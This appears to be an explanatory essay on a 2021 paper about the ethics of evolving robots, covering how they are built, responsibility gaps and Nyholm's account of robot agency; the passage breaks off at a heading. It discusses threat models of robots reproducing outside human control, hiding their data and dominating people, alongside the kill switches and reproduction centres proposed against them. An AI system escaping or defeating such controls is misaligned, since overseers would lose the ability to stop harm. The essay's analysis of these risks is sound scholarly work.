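# Gusz Eiben and Sven Nyholm on responsibility for evolved robots and their moral status

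## How robots evolve and why that raises new ethical questions

Robot evolution produces robots through repeated variation and selection, modeled on biological evolution. An evolved robot's body, controller (the software that moves the body) or both result from this process rather than from a human's direct design. Near the end of the twentieth century, computer scientists began to use simulated evolution to search for solutions to hard design problems, and roboticists then applied the same algorithms to robots. Engineers hope for machines that can adapt to places where people can't easily go to redesign them, such as mines, nuclear power plants or other planets. Biologists would gain a second evolving system to experiment on, with every individual's ancestry on record.

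"Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns" is about how humans can control robot evolution responsibly and who is responsible for the robots it produces. Frontiers in Robotics and AI published the paper on 3 November 2021 as article 744590 of volume 8. Its four authors are Ágoston "Gusz" Eiben, a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam; Jacintha Ellers, an ecologist at the same university; Gerben Meynen, who works in philosophy there and in law at Utrecht University; and Sven Nyholm, a philosopher then at Utrecht. They do not state who wrote which part, so the claims belong to all four.

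### From genotype to working robot

Evolution needs selection and reproduction. For selection, the system tests each robot's behavior and gives the robots that work well a higher chance of becoming parents. Reproduction depends on a distinction from biology between the genotype, which is the digital specification that encodes a robot, and the phenotype, which is the physical robot built from it.

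Software first creates a new genotype, either by mixing the genotypes of two parents at random (recombination) or by making random changes to the genotype of one parent (mutation). A mutation might lengthen a limb or move a wheel. All of this happens in a computer, using decades-old methods from evolutionary computing. The next step, building the offspring's body, is the main technical difficulty.

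In 2021 no 3D printer could produce a complete robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors, so Eiben and colleagues describe a method that combines printed parts with ready-made components. The genotype specifies the shapes and sizes of the printed parts, the type, number and position of the components, and the properties of a suitable controller. Industrial robot arms collect the printed parts, fetch the components from a store and assemble the robot. The robot starts up once the control software is loaded onto its processor.

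In *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, Nitschke and Eiben add an infancy between a robot's birth and parenthood, during which it learns the skills that its surroundings and task require. Robots that learn these skills become "fertile adults". The system removes the others, which saves resources and keeps poor designs from reproducing. The title refers to *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play, which introduced the word "robot" and in which a human advises the last robots to breed like animals.

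### Simulation, self-copying and physical evolution

Researchers have used the language of evolution and reproduction to describe quite different achievements, and the ethical argument depends on which one is meant.

In the GOLEM project of 2000, the roboticists Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved robot bodies and controllers together, but only in simulation. The bodies were made of bars and linear actuators connected by free joints, and a neural network controlled them. After the evolution had finished, a commercial 3D printer made the parts. According to the review *Toward Growing Robots*, people had to assemble them by hand and add the motors.

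In 2005, a system built from cubic modules called Molecubes constructed a replica of itself from more modules. Eiben and colleagues include it in their timeline of landmarks but say it could not evolve. It had no genetic encoding and the replica was identical to the original, so there was no variation for selection to act on.

Physical evolution combines inheritance, variation and selection in hardware across generations. Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015), in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, came close to the full process with a "mother robot", a robotic arm that designed and assembled 500 small moving machines. The system placed each machine in a test area, analysed how it moved, and used the results to shape the next round of designs, without using simulation. IEEE Spectrum's *Mother Robots Build Children Robots to Experiment With Artificial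 Evolution* reported that fitness, the score on which selection acts, rose by more than 40 percent over ten generations in every experiment. However, the machines were simple and had no sensors, and only one existed at a time.

The researchers also told IEEE Spectrum that some robots with identical genomes behaved very differently. So even knowing a robot's full genome was not enough to predict its behavior.

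### Second-order engineering

Eiben and colleagues call robot evolution second-order engineering. In first-order engineering, people design and build a robot, whereas in second-order engineering they build an evolutionary system that produces the robots. Because nobody designs each robot, safety requirements have to apply to the people who set up the process.

The authors hold that chance and complexity weaken human influence over the resulting robots, for two reasons. Evolution is wasteful, producing a great many failures on the way to a successful form. If those failures are physical robots, there will be many arbitrary bodies, which raises the chance that one of them does harm. Evolution is also hard to predict. Large changes often arise when existing features combine in a new way and take on a new function, so a robot may acquire a capacity that nobody intended.

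People still write the genetic encoding, choose the mutation and recombination operators and, at least where the robots have an assigned task, decide what counts as good performance. The contrast with ordinary engineering is also less sharp than the paper suggests. Engineers already train many controllers by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error guided by a reward, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. But in robot evolution the body varies along with the behaviour, and each generation starts from parents that no person designed either, so departures from the designers' starting point can accumulate. Second-order engineering therefore does differ from ordinary engineering, though only in degree. This difference leads the authors to raise the possibility of a responsibility gap, where nobody can fittingly be held responsible for serious harm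 or risk, and to suggest that people may come to see such robots as a form of life.

### Three risks and three measures

Eiben and colleagues think that a robot with only animal-level intelligence could do significant damage because it has a body. Their concern therefore does not depend on superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human, which is often the focus of debates about dangerous AI. Ants and wasps are individually weak but achieve a great deal through numbers and cooperation, and evolved robots might do the same. Any risk assessment must also cover the robots' possible descendants.

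The authors name three risks:

- **Multiplication.** Robots that reproduce quickly could exhaust local space, energy or raw materials, much as a swarm of locusts strips the crops of a whole region although a single locust is harmless.
- **Maladaptation.** Selection for a task favours whatever gets the task done, whatever else it causes. Robots in need of building material might take houses apart for the stones.
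- **Domination.** Robots that became superior to humans in intellect, strength or emotional stability could end up arranging human life, as a parent restricts where a child may go. Nobody need be hurt, but people would lose some of their autonomy.

The three concerns are not equally well supported. Maladaptation requires only a selection criterion that leaves out something people care about, and an evolutionary system could have that flaw from the start. Multiplication requires robots that can obtain parts and energy without human help. The case for domination rests on an analogy, and the authors describe no path by which selecting robots for a task such as mine work would lead to domination.

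They propose guarding against these dangers through what the literature calls meaningful human control, which is control, possibly indirect, that is sufficient for humans to be responsible for what a system does. Their most concrete proposal is to make all new robots in a single reproduction centre, though they would also allow a few centres. Staff could count the robots, cap daily production, test each robot before release and use a kill switch to halt evolution by shutting down reproduction. Nitschke and Eiben recommend the same arrangement and warn against robotic equivalents of cell division, egg-laying or pregnancy, which would spread reproduction over the whole population.

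The other two measures are less developed. Prediction systems would simulate the course of evolution so that people could step in early. The authors concede that such modelling is not yet possible, but point out that weather and epidemic models are useful without being right in every detail. Value loading, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means building in goals that are safe for humans, such as having no wish to reproduce outside the centre. Evolving robots may change in ways that defeat any fixed measure.

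### Where the technology stands in 2026

Eiben and colleagues expected the first "(semi-)autonomously reproducing and evolving robots" to arrive "within a decade", or by about 2031. They wanted the ethical discussion to start early, because one that began only when the problems appeared would probably come too late.

Eiben's technical writing from the same period as the ethics paper describes work still needed before real robots could reproduce and evolve. In his review *Real-World Robot Evolution*, Eiben (2021) called for evolution that makes progress with few trials, and for robots and tasks much more complex than those in use. Nitschke and Eiben judged that as of 2022 real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve. They named printing as the main obstacle and thought that automated production of whole robots might become possible in the coming decade.

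The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a British and Dutch collaboration in which Eiben takes part, has worked on exactly this. Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics*, presented a full automated fabrication process and a first system that joins digital and physical evolution. They also set out three problems that stand in the way of continuous production:

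- Simulated evolution runs far faster than physical evolution, and it is unclear when the two should exchange results.
- The reality gap, the difference between a robot's simulated and actual behaviour, varies from one body to the next. In one earlier study it was larger for robots that dragged themselves along than for robots that walked. A correction that works for one design may therefore fail for its offspring.
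- A factory normally makes the same product over and over, whereas here every product is new. The limits of the machinery also restrict which robots can evolve at all.

The best-known recent robots come from Sam Kriegman's laboratory at Northwestern University in Illinois. The university's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026) describes an algorithm that "bred" new designs by combining and mutating earlier ones, and quotes Kriegman calling the results the first robots to set foot outdoors after evolving inside a computer. The primary paper describes a different method. In *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots*, which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2026, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) started from a module with its own motor, battery and computer. Up to five such modules can be bolted together in hundreds of billions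 of ways. The team compressed these possibilities into an eight-dimensional space and searched it by Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses the scores of designs already tried to estimate which design to try next. Because the search involved no parents or mutation, these robots are strictly speaking optimised rather than evolved, although no human chose their body plans.

The team then assembled three of the designs, with three, four and five modules, and a fourth that people had designed by hand. The robots walked over grass, gravel, sand and mud without further training. The outdoor results did not determine which designs would become parents, and no second generation followed. Yu and colleagues write that the robots cannot yet add modules without help or make copies of themselves. The process still lacks reproduction in hardware, with inherited variation and with parents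 selected by how the physical robots perform.

A second paper from the laboratory, *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), does use an evolutionary algorithm. Guo and colleagues evolved robots that grip, turn and lift objects, without assuming that the robots should have fingers or a palm. One two-fingered design, printed and assembled, turned unfamiliar objects at an average of 1.39 radians per second, almost twice the rate of the best earlier optimised design. But evolution and learning took place entirely in simulation, "without feedback from the real environment". Guo and colleagues consider evolution without simulation prohibitively expensive for all but the simplest robots, and cite the mother robot of 2015 as an example of the exception.

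Work at Columbia University, again with Hod Lipson, focuses on reproduction. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed a robot of five modules that docks with five loose ones, folds them into a second robot of the same shape and separates from it. They repeated the process with a three-module design. A human operator steered the parent throughout, and they report one successful run per design. The copy is structurally identical to the parent, so selection has no variation to act on, and they have not tested whether the copy can reproduce.

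The 2021 forecast still has about five years to run, but on a lenient reading of "semi-autonomously", the mother robot had met it six years before the paper appeared. Since the authors list that experiment among their landmarks, they presumably meant that capable robots with sensors would replace one another without manual assembly. The Northwestern and Columbia projects have not reached that point, because researchers at Northwestern choose which designs to build, and at Columbia a person steers the robot that does the building.

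## Whether anyone is responsible for what an evolved robot does

When an ordinary machine causes harm, responsibility usually falls on its operator or its manufacturer. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explained this division by arguing that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives. The manufacturer passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies how the machine will behave. For example, if a candle burns a house down in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

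Machines that learn don't fit this arrangement, because their behaviour comes to depend on what happens to them after they leave the factory. Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents chose the gallop. A responsibility gap, in Matthias's sense, arises when nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up such machines, so it would have to change its moral practice and laws.

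Matthias's abstract already lists genetic algorithms, a form of simulated evolution, among the techniques that produce the responsibility gap. He pointed out that with a genetic algorithm, the programmer still decides which symbols a genome may contain and what they mean. With genetic programming, where evolution writes the program itself, the programmer loses even that control and becomes a creator of "software organisms". The robots that Eiben and colleagues describe are closer to the genetic algorithm, since people decide what a genotype can specify.

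Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" (2007) applied the worry to weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow argued that if such a weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, it is unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer, who did not control the choice, and pointless to punish the machine. He concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

### The argument about evolved robots

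Eiben and colleagues define the responsibility gap more broadly than Matthias does. For them, a gap exists if something could do serious harm and somebody ought to be responsible for that danger, yet "no obvious candidate" can be found. This definition covers risks as well as harms that have already happened. It also covers cases where a suitable person exists but is hard to identify, which Matthias's definition does not.

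The authors separate two kinds of responsibility. Backward-looking responsibility concerns whom to blame after something has gone wrong. Forward-looking responsibility concerns who must do what to keep the process under control. Their argument for a possible gap is mainly about blame, and has three steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they have some control over it.
2. Random mutation and recombination, repeated over generations, weaken the control of the people who designed the genetic code and the operators that vary it.
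3. It is therefore unclear how far those people are responsible for effects that appear several generations later.

Eiben and Nyholm present the first step as the usual view and do not defend it. The second step is convincing for particular traits, because nobody chooses the limb or habit that appears in the fortieth generation. It is less convincing for the process as a whole. As long as people can stop production, they control whether there is a fortieth generation, and that control does not shrink over the generations. The conclusion is suitably modest, since Eiben and Nyholm call the extent of responsibility unclear and do not say that there is none.

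Forward-looking responsibility is easier to assign, because it depends on what people can do now. Eiben and colleagues add that nobody can control the process effectively unless people take responsibility for parts of it. So responsibility helps create control as well as depending on it. Buddeberg (2026) writes in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the debate about AI has focused more on attributing actions to people than on duties of care.

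### Tracking, tracing and monitoring

To say how much control is enough, Eiben and colleagues use an account from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). The account, developed with autonomous weapons in mind, sets two necessary conditions.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that it would have behaved differently if the morally relevant facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the failure of tracking with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did this by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

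The relevant reasons may belong to designers, programmers, legislators or policymakers as well as to the system's user, and they need not be good. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon still tracks the commander's reasons, and the commander is plainly to blame.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand two things, or be in a position to understand them. The first is what the system can do and what effects it may have. The second is that others may rightly hold that person to account for those effects. The condition is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who is incapable at the moment of the crash but responsible because of an earlier decision to drink. The same person must meet both requirements. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but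 assume that its use is the commanders' business, and the commanders accept responsibility without knowing the limits, the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

Eiben and colleagues restate tracking as alignment with human values and interests, which rules out the commander's unlawful weapon. They also adopt a monitoring requirement from Nyholm's 2020 book *Humans and Robots*, that people should ideally be able to follow the robots' evolution as they follow a parcel in the post. This adds to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, since they had noted that their own terms do not quite match the usage in transport.

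Eiben, Nyholm and their co-authors wrote in 2021 that their control measures satisfy tracking "to a significant extent", because staff at the reproduction centre could watch how the robots develop and use the kill switch if the robots began to act against human interests. This works only if the staff count as part of the system, since the staff, not the robots, respond to the reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do include human operators in the system, so counting the staff is legitimate. But the control is crude, because the kill switch prevents new robots from being made and does not stop those already at large.

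Eiben and Nyholm are more pessimistic about tracing, because nobody yet understands well enough how robot evolution unfolds. They hope research on evolving robots will provide this understanding. Meanwhile, staff could log every genotype and the robots' whole family tree. They could also inspect each new genotype before building the robot, and destroy any genotype that failed a safety test. In case robots evolved to stop sharing their data, each could carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box.

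After an accident, a family tree would help investigators find when a harmful trait first appeared and which selection decisions let it spread. It could lead them to the right person, but it could not make up for any understanding that person lacked at the time. Genotype screening happens before any harm and gives someone a definite duty to prevent it. Its weakness is that a genotype does not fully determine behaviour, as the mother robot experiment showed.

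### An invented case: robots that dismantle houses

The idea of robots that dismantle houses comes from Eiben and colleagues, but the details here are invented. A company uses evolved robots to collect building stone from an abandoned quarry, and a manager chooses the weight of stone delivered per day as the selection criterion. The first robots pick up loose blocks. After thirty generations, some have long arms and strong grippers and pull stones out of nearby field walls. Ten generations later, their descendants take apart a cottage and injure the person living there. Every robot had passed the reproduction centre's safety test, which took place in a yard without buildings.

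| Person | Do the robots track this person's reasons? | Does the harm trace to this person's understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer who designed the mutation and recombination operators | No. The programmer wanted varied bodies, not damage to homes. | Partly. The programmer knows that long arms can arise, but may not know what task the company will select for. |
| Manager who set the selection criterion | Only in part. The robots deliver stone, but not from where the manager assumed it would come. | Yes. Weight alone does not distinguish a quarry from a cottage, and a manager can expect to answer for such an omission. |
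| Operator of the reproduction centre | No. The operator wanted to keep dangerous robots from leaving the centre. | Yes, once news of the field walls had reached the centre. Before that, it depends on whether anyone should have tested the robots near buildings. |
| Regulator who approved the project | No. The robots ignore the property and safety laws that the regulator enforces. | Doubtful. The regulator could understand the risk, but does not design, program, operate or deploy the robots. |

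Tracking fails because people have an obvious reason to treat a stone in a wall differently from a stone on the ground, and neither the robots nor the centre's procedures respond to that reason. The selection criterion has the same fault as the wolf detector, because weight of stone went together with what people wanted inside the quarry but not outside it.

So the robots are outside meaningful human control, but there is no responsibility gap, because the manager was careless in setting the criterion. The centre's operator was also careless if production continued after reports of the field walls. Eiben and colleagues say only that meeting the conditions could help to fill a gap, which does not imply that there is a gap whenever a condition fails.

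Someone who argues that responsibility gaps exist needs a harder case. Suppose the manager had penalised all contact with buildings and the centre had tested thoroughly for such contact. The robots then evolve a way to dig for buried rubble, and the cottage collapses because they tunnelled under it. Everyone took reasonable precautions against the harms they could foresee, but the damage came from an ability nobody had considered.

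### The objection that there are no gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that even such a case contains a responsibility gap. They argue that either no one is to blame for the harm, so no blame is missing, or designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. On this view, the collapse of the cottage is an accident, like a crash involving a careful driver, unless someone should have anticipated the digging.

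In a later paper, *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that the concept of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a responsibility gap as a situation in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did but there is no human to blame. If blame is fitting, they reason, there is a reason to assign it, and a reason to do something implies that doing it is possible. It must therefore be possible to assign the blame, which contradicts the claim that there is no human to blame.

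Veluwenkamp and Hindriks trace part of the concept's appeal to a bad comparison. Sparrow observed that a human who did what an autonomous weapon did would immediately be charged with war crimes. They reply that a machine without moral agency is more like a young child, and that nobody feels something is missing when a young child isn't blamed.

They worry about a "control gap" between the control a machine has and the moral control it should have or at least imitate. A machine has a control gap when it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk, whether or not an accident has happened. The people who design, build and regulate the machine have a duty to close the gap by improving it, giving humans better control over it, adding safety barriers or restricting where it operates.

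This suits evolved robots because the risk they pose can change from one generation to the next. The first robots in the quarry may have had no control gap, while those that pulled down field walls had one before anybody was hurt. Someone would therefore have to repeat the safety assessment as the robots changed, not just approve them once at the start.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that a control gap in an artificial agent results from a failure by the people who enable it to operate. This claim is harder to apply to evolved robots, because a population of them might become too dangerous between two careful inspections without anyone having failed. They could answer that whoever started the process had to judge whether this risk was acceptable. That answer is plausible, but it makes responsibility depend almost entirely on a judgement made when people knew least about what would evolve.

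A defender can also reject the definition behind the charge of contradiction. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can attribute under leading theories and how much we should attribute according to robust intuitions. Such a mismatch is not a contradiction, since the theories may be incomplete or the intuitions wrong. The defender would still have to show that the intuition about the cottage does not come from imagining a human digging under it.

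The argument also does not undermine the 2021 paper's forward-looking concern that someone should take responsibility for the risks of robot evolution. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves demand something similar. Nyholm has continued to treat responsibility gaps as a problem that needs solving. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) offer "shared responsibilization" as a solution for medical systems whose workings are opaque.

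Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes to replace the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed. The "no obvious candidate" of the 2021 paper fits the epistemic concept, and logged family trees are a natural remedy for that kind of gap. The quarry has a control misalignment if the manager sees what the robots do but only the centre can stop production. The revision omits the claim that matters most to a defender of responsibility gaps, that nobody may be to blame for the collapsed cottage even when all the facts are known, although someone should be.

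### The view that too many people are responsible

Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2025) that when AI causes harm, many people are responsible. Kiener understands responsibility as answerability, a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to those it has harmed. People are answerable if they caused or contributed to a harm they had an obligation to guard against, even if they were not at fault. Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him.

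By this standard, the programmer, the manager and the centre's operator all owe the injured resident an answer, and so does the regulator if its approval contributed to the harm. A contribution made forty generations earlier still counts. Kiener holds that having only a small part in causing the harm may weaken the duty to answer but does not remove it.

The difficulty is then practical. There are too many people to hold them all answerable, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, similarly reduces the problem of responsibility for AI to collective agency and the older problem of "many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome. Robot evolution makes this worse by spreading the contributions over time, so some contributors may have left long before the harm occurs.

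Defenders of responsibility gaps can object that answerability is not blame, and that blame may still be missing. Kiener reasonably replies that they must explain why anyone would need blame once there is a fair system of answerability, which can itself uncover any fault. But Kiener's own account has a weakness when applied to evolved robots, because it relies on a general obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with an activity. House-dismantling could count as such a risk, since the 2021 paper mentions it, but an entirely new kind of harm might not, and Eiben and colleagues expect evolution to produce large, unpredictable innovations. If nobody had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, Kiener's condition would not make anyone answerable for it.

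When nobody seems responsible, Gong (2025) suggests choosing among the candidates by assigning responsibility primarily to those who voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that made the situation uncontrollable, and who expected to benefit. In the quarry, primary responsibility would fall on whoever decided to let robots evolve there for profit, even if that was many robot generations ago. The rule is less decisive for research driven by curiosity, which is how Eiben and colleagues describe most current work, because it is unclear what counts as a personal benefit. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could accept the rule and still claim to have been right, since it would be unnecessary if the ordinary standards always identified someone responsible.

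## How Nyholm's account of robot agency applies to evolved robots

Four years before the paper on robot evolution, Nyholm argued in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017) that there is much less reason to worry about responsibility gaps than many ethicists think. He was responding to writers such as Sparrow, who treat self-driving cars and military robots as independent decision-makers and then find nobody responsible for their decisions. Nyholm agrees that these machines are agents, but he argues that they normally act in collaboration with people, and that the people who start, supervise and manage the collaboration are responsible for what the robots do.

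### From basic to responsible agency

Nyholm classifies agents by what they can do. Basic agency, the simplest kind, is pursuing a goal in response to a representation of one's surroundings. A robot that can search a room for objects of a certain shape and put them in a bucket has basic agency. Principled agency adds rules that limit how the agent may pursue the goal, as the rules of a sport limit how a player may score. Supervised and deferential agency adds an authority, such as a referee, who can stop the agent or take over. Responsible agency requires the ability to understand criticism of one's actions and to defend or change them in response.

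A self-driving car has every kind of agency in Nyholm's account except responsible agency. It drives to a destination, follows traffic rules, and operates under a driver or engineers who can intervene, but it can't discuss whether it acted well. The same is largely true of a small child, although a child can do many more things.

Nyholm then asks who sets the goal. A child playing with toys while its parents watch is acting individually, because the child wanted to play. If a parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks that the job goes as the parent wants, the two are acting together, even if the child does all the raking. Self-driving cars and military robots are like the child with the rake, since a traveller or a commanding officer sets their goals.

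To show what his account implies about responsibility, Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. The adult is responsible because the adult started and managed the robbery and is the only one of the two capable of responsible agency. Nyholm thinks people are responsible in the same way for the robots they supervise.

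It can still be hard to say which people these are. In February 2016 a Google test car hit a bus, and Google accepted some responsibility. In May a man died when his Tesla, running on autopilot, collided with a truck, and Tesla maintained that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks either answer can be right, depending on whether the driver supervises the car or the company monitors and updates it. Five questions help to locate the responsible people:

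1. Under whose supervision and control is the robot operating?
2. Who can start it, take it over or at least stop it?
3. Whose preferences does its way of operating follow?
4. Who is in the better position to observe what it actually does?
5. Who understands how it works, at least in broad outline?

Ownership and professional roles matter as well, because some responsibilities don't depend on direct control.

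### Whose goals an evolved robot pursues

An evolved robot that finds and delivers stone has basic agency. It is less certain that it has principled agency, because engineers program a car to follow traffic rules, but a mutation can remove a rule from an evolved controller. Eiben and colleagues therefore want staff to check that each new robot still has the intended goals and values before it leaves the reproduction centre.

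Supervision is also incomplete. The driver of a self-driving car can stop it, but the proposed kill switch stops only the production of new robots. For each robot to count as supervised in Nyholm's sense, someone would also need to be able to stop robots already at work.

It is harder to say who sets the goal. In robot evolution, a person chooses the selection criterion, but each robot inherits whatever tendencies helped its ancestors score well, and the two can differ. Biological evolution favours animals that leave many descendants, but the animals themselves pursue food, shelter and mates. Similarly, robots selected for the weight of stone they deliver might evolve to seek out heavy objects. As long as the only heavy objects nearby are loose stones, the robots serve the manager's goal and "collaboration" is a fair description. They would no longer serve any goal of the manager's if they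 began taking apart the walls of a house.

This weakens the description of the robots' agency more than the conclusion that the manager is responsible. The manager still started the process, supervises it and benefits from it, which are the features that made the adult responsible for the bank robbery.

### Random mutation as a dangerous device

Nyholm also argues that unpredictability and lack of full control do not by themselves remove responsibility. Suppose someone chooses to use equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous and that they can neither predict nor control it. That person can sensibly be held responsible for any harm it causes. Nyholm infers that a machine's unpredictability casts doubt on human responsibility only if it comes from a significant form of autonomy or agency.

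The 2017 argument is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper, in which Eiben, Nyholm and colleagues say that random mutation and recombination make it unclear how far the designers are responsible for effects several generations later. A mutation operator is a randomising algorithm, and its designers know this. If the 2017 argument is sound, the randomness of mutation cannot cast doubt on their responsibility.

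Suppose, using invented figures, that each new robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a dangerous trait, and that a centre builds 50 robots a day, or 18,250 a year. The chance that none of the year's robots is dangerous is 0.9999^18,250, or about 16 percent, so the chance of at least one dangerous robot is about 84 percent. That chance passes 50 percent after about 139 days. Nobody can predict which robot will be dangerous or when it will appear, but the operator can foresee that one will probably appear within the year.

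The operator can also change the risk. If safety tests catch nine out of ten dangerous robots, the chance that at least one gets out within a year falls to about 17 percent. Cutting production from 50 robots a day to five, without any tests, has the same effect. People who can choose between an 84 percent risk and a 17 percent risk have a kind of control that matters for responsibility, even though they don't control individual mutations.

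The calculation assumes that the robots are independent and the rate is constant, but neither assumption holds when robots evolve. Relatives share genes, so dangerous robots would tend to appear in families. For the same average rate, this raises the chance of a year with no dangerous robots, and also of a year with a great many. If the dangerous trait helps robots meet the selection criterion, it will spread, and the rate will rise above the initial 1 in 10,000. An operator who knows how selection works can foresee this too.

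A more serious limit is that staff can test only for dangers that someone has thought of. They can check for robots that ram people or pull down walls, but they can't estimate the rate of an ability that nobody has imagined. They know only that evolution tends to produce surprises. This may be enough to make them answerable, since the user of the randomising device can be answerable without knowing what it will do. But it gives them less guidance on precautions, and so less opportunity to be careless.

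The doubt in the 2021 paper is therefore better supported by ignorance than by chance. It applies most strongly to the people the paper names, those who design the genetic code and the operators that vary it. A programmer who wrote a mutation operator for general use may know nothing about the mine where a company later runs it. The company chose to use the device, and Nyholm holds the user responsible in his example.

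### Robots inside and outside the reproduction centre

Eiben and colleagues mention a "Jurassic Park scenario", in which robots find a way to reproduce outside the centre. They consider it very unlikely but conceivable. No human would choose the parents, so survival and reproduction would become the only criterion of selection. The table applies Nyholm's five questions to robots of this kind and to robots that people select and build in a centre.

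| Question | Robots from a reproduction centre | Robots reproducing in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls them? | The centre's operator. | Nobody. |
| Who can start them, take over or stop them? | The operator can halt production, and can stop robots already at work if each has an off switch. | Perhaps someone able to capture them or cut off something they need. |
| Whose preferences do they follow? | Those of the person who chose the selection criterion, as far as it expresses them. | Nobody's. Whatever helps robots to survive and reproduce will spread. |
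| Who can observe them? | The operator, through tests, logs and the family tree. | People who happen to be nearby, unless the robots still send data. |
| Who understands them in outline? | The designers and the operator. | The original designers, but less with every generation. |

For robots from the centre, the answers point to the operator and whoever chose the criterion as candidates for responsibility. But the arrangement depends on the operator being willing to act. Eiben and colleagues warn that people may grow fond of robots with big eyes or lovable sounds and then hesitate to switch them off. The spared robots would leave more offspring, and selection would strengthen the effect.

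Nobody supervises the robots in the wild, and they no longer pursue a human goal. They are like the child with the toys, but without parents watching. As one safeguard, Eiben and colleagues propose making robots depend on an ingredient whose supply people restrict, which would preserve some control.

Nyholm accepts that genuine responsibility gaps could appear if people lost control of advanced robots that no longer collaborated with them, and leaves such cases for a different theory. The clearest example in the paper is a military robot that materialises out of nowhere and joins a battle. Like that robot, wild evolved robots lack human supervision, but people built their ancestors and set up the process that changed them.

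Whether that history is enough to make someone responsible depends on how the robots got out. Someone who deliberately released them would be like a person who puts a breeding pair of foxes on an island of ground-nesting birds. Foxes act on their own goals and multiply without help, and nobody can predict which nests they will rob. The person is still to blame for the loss of the birds, because foxes can't answer for themselves and the harm is of the kind one would expect. Nyholm also insists that people must design cars and weapons that they can control, update or at least stop. By that standard, giving up all means of stopping a population of robots is wrong, whatever the robots go on to do.

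If the robots escaped despite thorough precautions, the case for a gap is stronger. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would still deny it, and their reply is convincing for the first harm after an escape, but it becomes less satisfying with time because a population can outlast everyone who helped create it. A century later, those people might still deserve blame, but they would be dead and unable to contain the robots, warn the neighbours or pay for the damage. That would be a gap in the broad sense of the 2021 paper. A company or a state could fill it by accepting a lasting duty before the first robot is built.

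Evolution could also close the responsibility gap if wild robots came to understand criticism and to defend or change their conduct. They would then have responsible agency and could answer for themselves. The troubling cases are robots that are no longer supervised but are not yet responsible agents. A population that starts under supervision could remain at this stage for a very long time.

### Several people who are not working together

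One critic accepts that self-driving cars do not act independently of people, but denies that this rules out responsibility gaps. The answer to each of the five questions may be a different person. One person can stop the car, another updates its software, a third is best placed to watch it, and its driving style follows the preferences of a fourth. These people need not belong to one organisation or share a plan. The car may be collaborating with each of them separately, which does not make them jointly responsible for the result.

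Nyholm acknowledges the difficulty and leaves open whether a car's owner, who decides where to go, is more responsible than the manufacturer, which determines how the car gets there. The critic goes further, concluding that a responsibility gap can remain even after everyone involved has been identified, because nobody knows how to divide the blame. The small shares of blame may also add up to less than the harm seems to deserve. The philosopher John Danaher calls the result a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but no one is a fitting target.

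Robot evolution makes such cases more likely. A university might write the mutation software, a mining company might set the selection criterion, and a contractor might run the reproduction centre. Recombination adds a complication that cars do not have, because a robot's parents may come from two companies' populations. If the harmful behaviour needs a strong arm from one line and a digging habit from the other, neither company produced the danger alone, and each may have been unaware of what the other was breeding.

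The objection shows that Nyholm's questions identify who might be responsible but do not settle how much responsibility each party bears. It does not show that no one is responsible. It also gives a reason to centralise reproduction, in addition to the safety reasons in the 2021 paper. If one body had to approve every pairing and could halt production, most of the five questions would have the same answer, and the participants could agree on their duties before anything went wrong.

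### Collaborators or instruments

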